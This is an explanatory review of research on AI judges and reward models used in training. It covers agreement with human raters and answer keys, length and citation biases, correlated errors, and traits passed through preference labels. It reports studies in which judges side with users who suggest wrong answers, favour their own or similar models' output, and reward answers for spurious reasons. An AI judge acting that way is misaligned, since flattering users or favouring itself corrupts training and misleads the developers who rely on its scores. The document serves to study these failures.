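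Ideally, researchers would score a judge against both raters and known answers. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) did this for 16 judges and reward models. Its benchmark, *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, and the first score is how often a judge picks the same answer as the voter. The second score is how often the judge picks the correct answer when shown one correct and one incorrect answer to a question. These questions cover subjects such as mathematics, science and coding, and a program or an answer key can check the answers. Guessing would earn 50% on either score.

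| Judge | Agrees with arena voters | Picks the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the Arena-Hard prompt | 67.3% | 68% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the AlpacaEval prompt | 65.3% | 59% |
| A rule that prefers the longer answer | 59.8% | 46% |
| OffsetBias, a small reward model | 59.1% | 64% |

The length rule agrees with voters slightly more often than OffsetBias, which was trained on data meant to counter such biases. On questions with known answers, the length rule does worse than guessing, and OffsetBias beats the rule by 18 points. Changing Claude 3.5 Sonnet's prompt moves its agreement with voters by two points and its correctness by nine. Because the votes and the correct answers belong to different questions, we can't calculate $a$ and $b$ for these judges. But a developer who looked only at the votes would have had no reason to prefer OffsetBias to the length rule.

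These judges are old, but a similar question arises when newer ones are compared with the same votes. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the voters 62.7% of the time, down from 69.8% for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. On *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that mostly uses checkable criteria such as factual accuracy and following instructions, the newer model scored slightly higher, at 92.0% against 90.1%. Its lower agreement with voters could mean that it rejected answers they were wrong to like, as Judge A would, that its tastes differed from theirs on questions where their taste should count, or both.

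### Predicting the results of training

Developers who train with a judge care most about the resulting model. Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to test which measures of a judge predict how good that model will be. Each reward model scored 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The researchers used these scores to pair preferred answers with rejected ones, then trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B on each reward model's pairs. They trained with *direct preference optimization*, which learns from such pairs without a separate reinforcement learning stage. They then put the nine trained models on Chatbot Arena and collected 12,190 votes.

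Agreement with human votes was the best predictor of how the trained models ranked. The researchers report a correlation of 0.77 for their evaluations overall. Correctness predicted the ranking less well, which they attribute to voters not always preferring correct answers. But the difference is small. The correlations calculated from the published scores are about 0.7 for agreement with voters and 0.6 for average correctness, and nine models are too few to tell these apart.

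Voters on the same website supplied the preferences that the reward models had to predict and also judged the trained models. If voters like long answers, a reward model that scores long answers highly will agree with the voters more often, and the model trained with it will win more votes. The experiment therefore supports using agreement with voters to predict what voters will like, but it can't show that agreement predicts which model gives better answers. When Frick and colleagues corrected the final ranking for length and formatting, agreement with voters predicted the ranking slightly less well, while correctness predicted it just as well as before.

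Malik and colleagues measured the results with benchmark tasks instead of votes. In their own benchmark, a reward model must pick the one right answer among four, so the score measures accuracy rather than agreement with raters. Across 113 reward models, the score correlated at 0.87 with the results of best-of-16 sampling on mathematics, coding, factual questions and similar tasks. It predicted the results of reinforcement learning less well in a test of 17 reward models. The lowest scorers gave poor results, but those scoring from about 50% to 68% trained models of roughly equal quality. Some of the top scorers did badly, apparently because they were built from a different model than the one being trained. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary for good training but not sufficient.

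Lai and colleagues found a more striking failure with two judges that write out their reasoning before choosing. Qwen3-14B agreed with the arena voters 65.2% of the time and RRM-32B 65.1%, and their scores on two other benchmarks were nearly as close. The researchers then used each judge to train a copy of the same smaller model. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but only the model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. The average score of the model trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

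Their explanation is that a judge can choose the right answer for a bad reason. In their example, a user says a presentation went terribly. One answer is sympathetic and uses bullet points, and the other is cold and clinical. A judge that prefers the sympathetic answer because of its bullet points agrees with the human rater, but a model trained on its verdicts learns to use bullet points. When RRM-32B's verdict matched the voters' choice, its reason didn't fit the reference explanation 62% of the time, compared with 37% for Qwen3-14B. Across the judges in the training experiments, agreement with voters had a correlation of only 0.22 with the results, while the share of verdicts that were right for the right reason had a correlation of 0.96.

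The 0.96 calls for some caution because it rests on a handful of judges, including two that Lai and colleagues had trained to give such reasons. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference explanations and decided whether a judge's reasons matched them. For the arena votes, it wrote each explanation after learning which answer had won, so it would have justified mistaken votes too. However, the collapse under RRM-32B doesn't depend on these explanations, and a developer who validated the two judges by their agreement with voters would have had no warning of it.

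## Can AI judges correct the errors of human raters?

When an AI judge disagrees with human raters, it may be correcting their mistakes or making its own. How often it corrects them depends on $b$, its accuracy on the items the raters get wrong. There are good reasons to expect $b$ to be high.

Some errors by human raters come from a lack of effort or knowledge. An AI judge can read all of a long answer, while a hurried rater may not. It has learned from far more medical and legal text than any crowdworker has read. It can also check claims by searching the web or running code, and can do this for thousands of answers without getting tired.

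AI judges may also correct for human raters' tastes, such as a preference for long or flattering answers. A developer can have the judge apply a written rule, such as "ignore length", to every pair. The judge is also outside the conversation, so an answer that flatters the user doesn't flatter the judge. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) supports this last point with experiments in which language models accepted a conflicting answer more often when a user presented it as a rebuttal than when the models compared the two answers side by side. A model that gives in too easily in conversation may therefore still be a reasonably firm judge.

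These are reasons to expect AI judges to correct human raters' errors. To show that they do, researchers have to have people and AI judges rate the same items, then compare both sets of ratings with a better reference.

### Accuracy on the same items

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI judge with 475 people at checking the accuracy of sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. Each of the 1,918 sentences had a reference label, accurate or inaccurate, from a group of high-quality human raters. The AI judge split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web for evidence on each, picked out quotations and used them to reach a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and the researchers took the most common verdict. The 475 people came from a recruitment platform that hadn't selected them for skill at fact-checking, and they could also search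 the web.

The judge assessed 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for a majority vote (with five or six ratings for a typical sentence). The researchers counted "can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer, so some of the gap may reflect caution rather than error.

This is good evidence that the AI judge corrected rater errors, although in a validation study that used these raters as its gold standard, many of the judge's right answers would have counted as wrong. Web access alone can't explain why the judge did better, since the raters had it too. The judge's systematic procedure or the 50 repetitions may explain it, but the experiment doesn't separate the two. Because the reference labels also came from people, the result shows that the judge came closer to careful raters' judgments than ordinary raters did.

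On harder material, the lead nearly disappears. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 3,957 questions with reliable reference answers from eight datasets. The questions covered facts, reasoning, bias, deception by AI models and unsafe plans by AI agents, among other things. Committees of three people, again from a recruitment platform, were right on 62.5% of the questions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. The published figures are enough to work out how the errors overlapped:

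| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Committee right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| Committee wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

The committees were wrong on 37.5% of the questions. Sonnet was right on about 41% of those ($b$), or 15.5% of all questions, and on about 80% of the questions that the committees got right ($a$). Replacing the committees with Sonnet would therefore remove about 16 errors per 100 questions and add about 13. Replacing them with a Gemini model would remove about 14 and add 13.

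Shi and colleagues kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, because they wanted questions that both people and AI would sometimes get wrong. Sonnet would probably do better on a typical set of questions. Still, the results show that a judge can be slightly more accurate than human raters overall while leaving most of the raters' errors uncorrected.

The balance also varied by subject. On bias and fairness, the AI often got cases right that the committees got wrong. The reverse was relatively common on deception, even though one of the two deception datasets consists of records of AI agents at work, where we might expect the AI to have an advantage because it doesn't get tired of reading.

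### Agreement with specialists

Many specialist questions have no answer key, so researchers compare AI judges with experts. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.5 to compare reports on machine learning written by an automated research system. To check its judgments, they recruited 50 people with graduate degrees and expertise in computer science or AI, and assigned five to each of ten pairs of reports. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts on 68% of judgments, while experts agreed with each other 58% of the time.

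It is tempting to conclude that GPT-5.5 is right more often than a typical expert. But nobody knew which report in each pair was better, and the two percentages are compatible with opposite conclusions. GPT-5.5 sided with the expert majority on eight of the ten pairs. With five experts per pair, an average agreement of 58% between experts implies that a typical expert sided with the majority on 72–78% of judgments, depending on how the votes split. We can then work out everyone's accuracy under two extreme assumptions:

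| | GPT-5.5 is right | An average expert is right |
|---|---|---|
| The majority chose the better report in all ten pairs | 80% | 72–78% |
| The majority chose the worse report in all ten pairs | 20% | 22–28% |

In the first case GPT-5.5 is slightly better than the average expert, and in the second it is slightly worse. The second case is unlikely, but it could happen if, for example, experts shared a taste for polished reports and misjudged several pairs as a result. The lead in agreement is also uncertain, because with so few pairs the 95% confidence interval for the 68% runs from 54% to 80%. Artiles and colleagues use the result to argue that the judge tracks expert opinion, which is a weaker claim than saying the judge improves on it.

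The older study *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) found less agreement between an AI judge and experts. The researchers wrote 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health, and had two models answer each. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compared the answers in their own field, as did ten lay people per field. GPT-4 compared the answers in both fields, with and without being told to act as an expert.

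| Agreement on which answer was better overall | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 with experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 acting as an expert, with experts | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4 with lay people | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4 acting as an expert, with lay people | 76% | 76% |

The four-point gain from the expert role amounts to only one question in 25. The written explanations are more informative. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it suggested a diagnosis from a couple of nonspecific symptoms. GPT-4 often missed such problems. It also tended to treat the more detailed answer as clearer, while the experts wanted advice that a patient could easily understand.

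GPT-4 is long out of date, and newer judges may have closed this gap. In the emotional-support study by Chi and colleagues, AI judges from 2026 came closer to the trained raters than lay raters did. To explain GPT-4's higher agreement with lay people, Szymanski and colleagues suggest that models learn lay tastes because lay people supply most of the preferences used to train them.

### Biases learned from preferences

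If this explanation is right, a judge trained on human preferences may repeat the errors that developers want it to correct. Researchers can test whether biases pass from preferences to judges by planting one in the training data. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes an experiment that added "Yes, you are right." to the beginning of some responses in a preference dataset, so that a model could mistake the phrase for a sign of quality. A standard reward model trained on these data was generally less accurate on ordinary examples than models designed to resist such biases, particularly when many responses contained the phrase.

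In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) planted a gender bias in the preference labels for a task in which a model recommends one of two jobs to a person. They changed some of the labels to favour the job that fits the gender stereotype. Ordinary reward models learned the bias and passed it on to the language models trained with them. Those language models also recommended films along stereotyped lines, though their training had been about jobs.

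Experiments with planted biases show that biases can be inherited, but planted biases are stronger and simpler than the tastes of real raters. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) looked for biases already present in five reward models. To measure sycophancy, they selected questions on knowledge, reasoning and mathematics for which a reward model scored the correct answer highest. They then added a suggested answer to the user's message and scored the options again.

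| Reward model | Sides with a user who suggests a wrong answer | Sides with a user who suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (an older model) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

Because each reward model had already picked the right answer without help, the ideal figures are 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. Even the best model sided with a mistaken user about a quarter of the time. Sycophancy doesn't explain all of these errors. The DeBERTa model dropped the right answer 40% of the time even when the user endorsed that answer, so almost any change to the prompt may have changed its scores. The AllenAI model is a clearer case of sycophancy, since it nearly always sided with users who were right and usually sided with users who were wrong.

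An AI judge can favor answers that flatter the user, even though the flattery isn't aimed at the judge. The user's opinion is part of the prompt, and if the judge has learned that people like answers that agree with them, it may give those answers higher scores.

Fein and colleagues found a similar problem with confidence. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers and left others direct. A good judge should rank direct correct answers highest, followed by hedged correct answers, hedged wrong answers and direct wrong answers. All five reward models preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. Hedging the correct answer also lowered their accuracy by 22.6% on average, because they often scored a confident wrong answer higher. Human raters in experiments by Hosking and colleagues also missed more errors in assertive texts, so the reward models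 had much the same weakness as people here.

The results for length are more mixed. On school maths problems, the researchers compared wrong answers of about 184 words with correct answers that averaged either 171 or 477 words. The DeBERTa model favoured long answers, as one would expect if it had copied human tastes. Several newer models favoured short ones, and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had chosen training data to prevent a preference for length, and apparently overcorrected. So judges don't simply copy raters' biases, and trying to remove a bias can create the opposite one.

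Preference data aren't the only cause of these biases. The three Skywork models went through the same training process but started from different language models, and their rates of siding with a mistaken user ranged from 24% to 43%.

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the biases from inside the reward models. A reward model converts a prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, $\mathbf{h}$, and calculates the score from that list. The researchers averaged $\mathbf{h}$ over many hedged answers and over the same answers without the hedge. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $\mathbf{p}$ that represents hedging. They then subtracted whatever part of $\mathbf{h}$ lay along that direction:

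$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{null}} = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\,(\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the score no longer depends on $\mathbf{h}$'s position along $\mathbf{p}$. This reduced the penalty for hedging, and a similar correction reduced the length biases. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 barely changed, from 70.1% to between 69.3% and 70.1%. But the method failed for sycophancy, because making the models side less often with users who were wrong also made them side less often with users who were right, or caused other problems. The direction for agreement apparently also carries information that the models need to recognize good answers.

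All five are trained reward models that output a score, and the tests used questions with checkable answers. A large language model given written criteria might avoid some of these errors, because its developer can tell it what to ignore.

### Telling a judge what to ignore

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* tests such an instruction. Four open-weight AI judges compared 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions on which 102 researchers had already voted. All the answers had citations. The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changed when it had one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival, with the other measured features held equal.

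| Feature | Researchers | Llama 3.3 | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 | Skywork-Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −1.2 | +10.1 | +11.1 | +9.4 | 0.0 |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −2.1 | +1.4 | −0.4 | −12.8 |
| Variety of sources cited | +1.8 | +7.5 | +5.2 | +6.2 | +7.0 |

The researchers whose votes the judges were supposed to predict showed no clear preference for length. Three of the four judges strongly favoured longer answers, so that preference didn't come from the researchers. Length didn't affect the choices of the fourth judge, which its developers had trained specifically to compare answers, but it strongly penalised citations.

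The study then repeated the test with an instruction not to let length influence the verdict. For the three judges that favoured length, this changed only 2–3% of verdicts. As a rough estimate, if length moves the result by about ten points per standard deviation, and a typical pair differs in length by about 0.8 standard deviations, removing the effect would change about 8% of verdicts. Most of the length effect therefore probably remained. Asking the judges to reason step by step changed more verdicts, between 5% and 16%, but we can't tell from this whether the new verdicts were better.

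People can also favour length more than AI judges do. On a second, much smaller dataset of 169 pairs, the same increase in length raised an answer's chance of winning by 21 points among 31 annotators with PhD-level expertise, and by 6–11 points among the three AI judges that favoured length. All of these pairs compared the same two models, so some of the annotators' apparent preference for length may have been a preference for whichever model tended to write longer answers. The annotators also penalized answers whose citations didn't match their reference lists, but none of the AI judges clearly did.

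To test how the judges used citations, the study altered the reference lists and left the answers unchanged. The judges were less likely to choose an answer when its references had wrong but possible publication years. Future years, which are impossible, had a smaller effect, so the judges' reactions were not proportional to how obvious the errors were. Unlike the human annotators, the judges couldn't open the cited sources. Giving them that access might help more than adding another line to the prompt.

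Gaebler and colleagues found a similar gap between instructions and judges' behaviour on sycophancy. They gave three small open models Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy, and asked each model to rank candidate answers by it. Each model also scored every answer on 89 criteria drawn from the constitution. A weighted sum of these scores predicted the model's rankings, and the weights showed what it rewarded.

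An answer that agrees with the user may simply be right, so to score sycophancy, the judge compared the answer with new ones to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. If the substance differed, the original answer counted as more sycophantic.

For Google's Gemma 3, the weight on sycophancy was positive. With the other criteria held equal, the model ranked sycophantic answers higher, against the instructions in its constitution. The weight was close to zero for Qwen3 and negative for OpenAI's GPT-OSS. All three models were given the same written principle, and a developer who had read only the prompt would have expected a negative weight for each.

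Because the weight on sycophancy was visible, the researchers could change it. They penalized sycophancy, used the new weights to select the best answers, and fine-tuned each model on those answers. They then asked the models to rate a text after the user said they liked it, and again after the user said they disliked it. The penalty substantially narrowed the gap between the two ratings for all three models, even for types of text that weren't in the training data. Some of the gap remained, partly because the judges' sycophancy scores were imprecise.

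The same design limited the planted gender bias. The criteria could record that a model treated men and women differently, but not which it favoured, so the reward couldn't directly encode the stereotype. In both cases the rule worked because the researchers built it into the reward calculation, where the judge's preferences couldn't easily override it. These were small models, however, and the best judges of late 2026 may follow written rules more reliably. A developer would have to check that for each judge and rule.

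### When a correction can be trusted

Even an accurate judge is wrong in some of its disagreements with raters, so developers would like to know which disagreements to trust. In the fact-checking experiment, the judge's consistency was a useful guide. Jain and colleagues measured its confidence as the share of repeated runs that reached the same verdict. (The middle row below follows from the other two.)

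| Sentences | Number | AI judge | Majority of human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |
| Judge's confidence above 62% | 1,638 | 92% | 82% |
| Judge's confidence 62% or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |

Using the judge's verdict when it was confident and the human majority's otherwise gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%, higher than either alone. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using these same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

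The gain disappeared when Shi and colleagues set their thresholds on one group of questions and tested them on another. They tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures, and human and AI answers. Even with the best rule for each combination, chosen after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone. Someone who always knew whether to trust the committee or Sonnet would have reached 78% accuracy. The judges' confidence gave some indication of when they were right, but not enough to get close to 78%.

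Another option is to show people the judge's work and let them decide. Shi and colleagues showed raters up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short explanation. On the questions Sonnet got wrong, committees were right 36.7% of the time without these answers and 20.6% with them. This wasn't a controlled experiment, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. Jain and colleagues had more success showing only the judge's search results and quotations, without its verdict or reasoning. When raters had this help on the 280 uncertain sentences, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%, but the benefit disappeared as they gained practice.

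The case for correction is therefore strongest when the claims are factual and checkable, the judge gathers evidence about them, and the reference labels are better than the raters' own verdicts. Even then, the judge had a clear advantage only where its repeated verdicts mostly agreed. There is also good evidence that developers can reduce a particular bias, such as sycophancy, by measuring it separately and penalizing it in the reward.

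Elsewhere, developers mostly assume that correction happens. Those who write "ignore length" in a prompt assume that the judge will comply, but the open models in the citation study mostly failed to do so. Those who replace lay raters with an AI judge for questions about diet or therapy assume that the judge's knowledge outweighs any lay tastes it has learned. Agreement with experts supports this assumption only as far as the experts are right.

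## How independent are AI judges of the models they judge?

An AI judge can draw on far more information than a human rater and still miss an error, because the judge and the model that wrote the answer may have learned the same falsehood from similar text.

Suppose two judges each give the right verdict on 90% of 1,000 answers, so each misjudges 100. If their errors are independent, the second judge will be right on about 90 of the 100 answers the first misjudges, leaving about ten that both get wrong. If their errors are identical, both will get all 100 wrong.

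| | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| First judge's mistakes that the second catches | 90 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Agreement rate between the two | 82% | 100% |
| Accuracy of a majority vote among three such judges | 97.2% | 90% |

The two judges agree perfectly in the case where the second judge is useless. *Correlated errors* are mistakes that two judges, or a judge and the model it grades, share more often than chance predicts. Real judges fall between the two columns.

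### How alike are different models' mistakes?

A raw agreement rate can't answer this, because two accurate models agree mostly by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that allows for accuracy. It has the same form as Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{n-1}$$

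Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the chance that the two models pick the same option on a multiple-choice question, $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities they give to the correct option, and $n$ is the number of options. Two models that are each right on 60% of four-option questions would pick the same option on about 41% of them if their answers were independent. If they actually pick the same option on 70%, $\kappa_p$ is 0.49.

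The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model's mistakes with those of models from other developers in the same group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) took a simpler approach and counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. For 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

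Picking a judge from another company helps less than one might hope. On HELM, sharing a company raised a pair's agreement on errors by about two percentage points, while one standard deviation of extra accuracy in either model raised it by more than five. (On Hugging Face the order reversed. Sharing a company or a base architecture added seven or eight points, and accuracy only one or two.)

Random guessing is a low baseline, though, because exam writers choose wrong options that tempt people. Answer keys also contain errors, which matter more for strong models. If 2% of the keys are wrong and a model answers those questions correctly, they make up 4% of its apparent errors if it scores 50%, but 20% if it scores 90%. Some of the apparent errors that strong models share could therefore be correct answers. This explanation works less well for Goel and colleagues' result, because they chose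 benchmarks that leading models were still some way from mastering.

### What shared errors do to a judge's scores

To see how correlated errors distort grading, Kim and colleagues treated one model's answers as the answer key and graded the others against them. The distortion is then

$$\text{judged accuracy} - \text{true accuracy} = P(\text{same wrong answer}) - P(\text{judge wrong, model right})$$

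Shared mistakes raise a model's score, and right answers that the judge doesn't have lower it. Take a judge that is right on 80% of four-option questions:

| Model being graded | True accuracy | Judge wrong, model right | Same wrong answer | Accuracy according to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, independent errors | 60% | 12% | 2.7% | 50.7% |
| Weaker model, mostly shared errors | 60% | 2% | 10.8% | 68.8% |
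| Stronger model | 95% | 15% | 3% | 83% |
| Exact copy of the judge | 80% | 0% | 20% | 100% |

The judge ranks its own copy above a model that is right far more often. If the judge's errors were independent of the models' errors, it would underrate the weaker model too. Kim and colleagues found that, in the real data, judges consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. Overrating on that scale is hard to explain unless the judge and the weaker models share many errors.

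In a test closer to normal practice, Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers that 39 models gave to 8,707 questions as right or wrong, without seeing the solutions. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was right more often on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). The average correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score the judge gave it was 0.84. That figure is inflated because better models also tend to resemble capable judges, but after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge.

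Goel and colleagues call this *affinity bias*, after research showing that recruiters favour candidates with skills like their own. Shared ignorance might be enough to produce the result, without the preference for similar models that the name implies. A judge that has learned a wrong answer will mark it correct whichever model gives it, so hiding the author's identity or rewriting the answer in a neutral style wouldn't help.

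They also found, in 12 pairings of a small supervisor with a larger student across 15 tasks, that the student gained more when the two models' initial mistakes were less alike. On average, the student started at 75.1% accuracy, learned from a supervisor with 79.2% accuracy, and finished at 82.5%. So a judge with different knowledge can teach a model something, even if the judge is not especially accurate.

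### Different designs with the same errors

The models in both studies are out of date. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) provides evidence from September and October 2026, using five judges that differed in design as well as developer. Two of them, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, were *decision models*, which give a probability for each permitted answer and write no reasoning. The other three were ordinary language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, which reason before they answer. All five applied the same written criteria to essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already scored.

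The researchers took the 84 mistakes on graded scales about which Jev was most confident, 12 from each of seven datasets. The three language models gave 252 verdicts on these mistakes, and 242 (96%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. Independent errors would have produced about 50%. That baseline is the rate at which each language model gave the same wrong score to other items with the same criterion and human label, so it is high because it already allows for shared habits such as marking low. For the Decider's confident mistakes, 86.5% of verdicts repeated the wrong answer, compared with a baseline of 48%. With more expensive language models as judges, the shares fell only to 95% for Jev and 80% for the Decider.

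"Wrong" here means different from the human label, and the label itself may be wrong. On the datasets with several raters per item, 62 of Jev's 72 confident mistakes were on items where the raters disagreed with each other. The judges also used criteria that the researchers had reworded, while the raters followed each dataset's own instructions, so the raters may have shared conventions that were missing from the judges' criteria.

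These doubts make it less certain how many of the shared verdicts were mistakes, but they don't make the judges more useful as checks on one another. Sending Jev's uncertain cases to a language model raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even when the researchers chose the cut-off using the test items. Pooling the judges' verdicts brought no clear gain either. Training data is one way errors could spread. The Decider's published training code uses labels from an OpenAI model in the same series as one of the language models it was compared with.

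### Grading questions the judge can't answer

If a judge marks answers by comparing them with what it has learned, it should do worst on the questions it would get wrong itself. In *No Free Labels* (2025), Krumdick and colleagues tested this on conversational questions, including new ones about finance and business, such as the differences between three methods of accounting for a stake in another company. People labelled each model's answer correct or incorrect. The judges could agree well with these labels overall and still do badly on the questions they couldn't answer, because those questions were a minority.

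The proposed remedy is to give the judge a correct answer written by a person. A weaker judge with good human-written references agreed with the annotators more than a stronger judge with model-written references did. A model-written reference may contain the error the judge needs to catch, whereas a human-written one brings in knowledge from outside the model. This still takes human work, since a person who knows the subject has to write an answer rather than choose between two.

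Law seems to pose a similar problem. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), three models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. They scored between 70 and 74 on the knowledge test, where the examiners expected more than 90. When another model graded the exam, its marks differed substantially from the examiners'. This shows that using a separate model as grader wasn't enough, though it doesn't show that the grader shared the candidates' misunderstandings.

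### Self-preference

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own output higher than it deserves. It is difficult to measure because a model that writes the best answers should rank them first. Researchers therefore need a way to establish which answers are best without relying on the model's own ratings.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a test in which the research group Epoch AI tried six recent models on its own work. Epoch graded the results by hand, which gave it a reference for checking the models' own judgments. The tasks include graphic design and planning research projects, and Epoch holds the models to the same standard as its staff, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which covers an earlier round. None of the six models met that standard on any task. The models also preferred their own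 output to better human work.

That result is worrying for anyone who wants today's best models to grade research, though favouritism may not be the cause. The same models had trouble picking out the key findings when they did the research themselves. A model with that weakness may also miss the key findings in a person's report, and so undervalue it, even if the model couldn't recognize its own writing. A judge from another company might have the same weakness.

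Without a reference of this kind, a judge's favorable rating of its own work is hard to interpret. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reported in November 2026 on a Carnegie Mellon test in which nine AI systems each wrote up 15 open scientific problems. GPT-6 Astra was both a contestant and the judge. It rated 11 of its own papers free of scientific integrity breaches, compared with six by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, four by Claude Opus 5.5 and none by the other six systems. Astra's papers may in fact have had the fewest breaches. Scientists agreed with about two-thirds of its verdicts on quality, but to detect self-preference we'd need to know whether their disagreements were concentrated on Astra's own papers.

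AI judges don't always favour their own answers. In *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026), the main judge, Qwen3.6-Plus, was also one of the ten models tested. Two other AI judges re-marked all 16,800 answers, and the comparison showed no significant favouritism towards Qwen models. Qwen3.6-Plus was slightly generous to itself compared with one judge and slightly harsh compared with the other. Many of the questions had answers that a program could check, such as numbers and dates, which leaves a judge less room for favouritism. But the comparison would not reveal whether all three judges overrated the same wrong answers.

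### Traits that pass through scores alone

A judge can also influence a model in ways unrelated to the quality of the model's answers. In *subliminal learning*, a model picks up a trait from training data that has no visible connection to that trait. In the original experiments, a "teacher" model with a trait such as fondness for an animal wrote lists of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those lists acquired the trait. An AI judge usually writes none of the text that a student learns from, so one might expect its scores not to pass on traits in this way.

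Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested that expectation in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*. A neutral student, Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote five continuations of a number sequence. The judge was a second copy of the same model, with an instruction saying it loved cats, lions or pandas. The researchers calculated how much more likely the judge was to produce each continuation with that instruction than without it. They labelled the highest-scoring continuation as preferred and the lowest as rejected, then trained the student on these pairs. For comparison, they trained another student with the labels reversed.

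They then asked both students 50 versions of a question about their favourite animal. After direct preference optimization, the student with the normal labels gave the judge's animal a higher probability than the other student on 82% of the questions for cats and 96% for lions, but only 52% for pandas. The labels had indicated only which of two lists of numbers was better. A second round of training strengthened the effect under ordinary fine-tuning but weakened it under direct preference optimization.

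Subtracting a neutral judge's scores isolates the trait, but real developers don't do this. When Magistrali and colleagues instead had the judge pick which of two lists it preferred, the results were weak and inconsistent, and for cats they went in the wrong direction.

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the subtraction and used a common form of reinforcement learning. In each step, the student writes eight lists of invented words or numbers in response to a prompt, and the judge gives list $i$ a score $r_i$, which is the log-probability that the judge would have written the list itself. Training depends on how each score compares with the other seven:

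$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

where $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight scores. Training makes lists with a positive $A_i$ more likely. The student's preference for an animal, $B$, then changes by roughly

$$\Delta B \approx \eta \sum_i A_i\, k_i$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $k_i$ measures how far making list $i$ more likely also makes the student favour the animal. A trait passes on if the judge tends to give higher scores to lists with a high $k_i$. The connection can be quite accidental. Judges told to love an animal favoured invented words that shared letters with its name, and with numbers, each animal shifted the judge slightly towards larger or smaller ones.

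The experiment had 48 combinations of conditions: two small student models, two ways of giving the judge its trait (an instruction or fine-tuning), words or numbers, and six pairs of animals. In each combination, the researchers trained matched students under two judges that preferred different animals, so that changes common to both students wouldn't count as transfer. They excluded two combinations because the students broke the format rules too often. In 17 of the remaining 46, the trait passed to the student at a 5% false-discovery rate, so about one of the 17 would be expected to be a false alarm. In all 17, the student shifted toward its own judge's preference. In two of these combinations, the researchers also tried rewarding both students with the average of the two judges' scores. The effect disappeared, although the students changed just as much overall.

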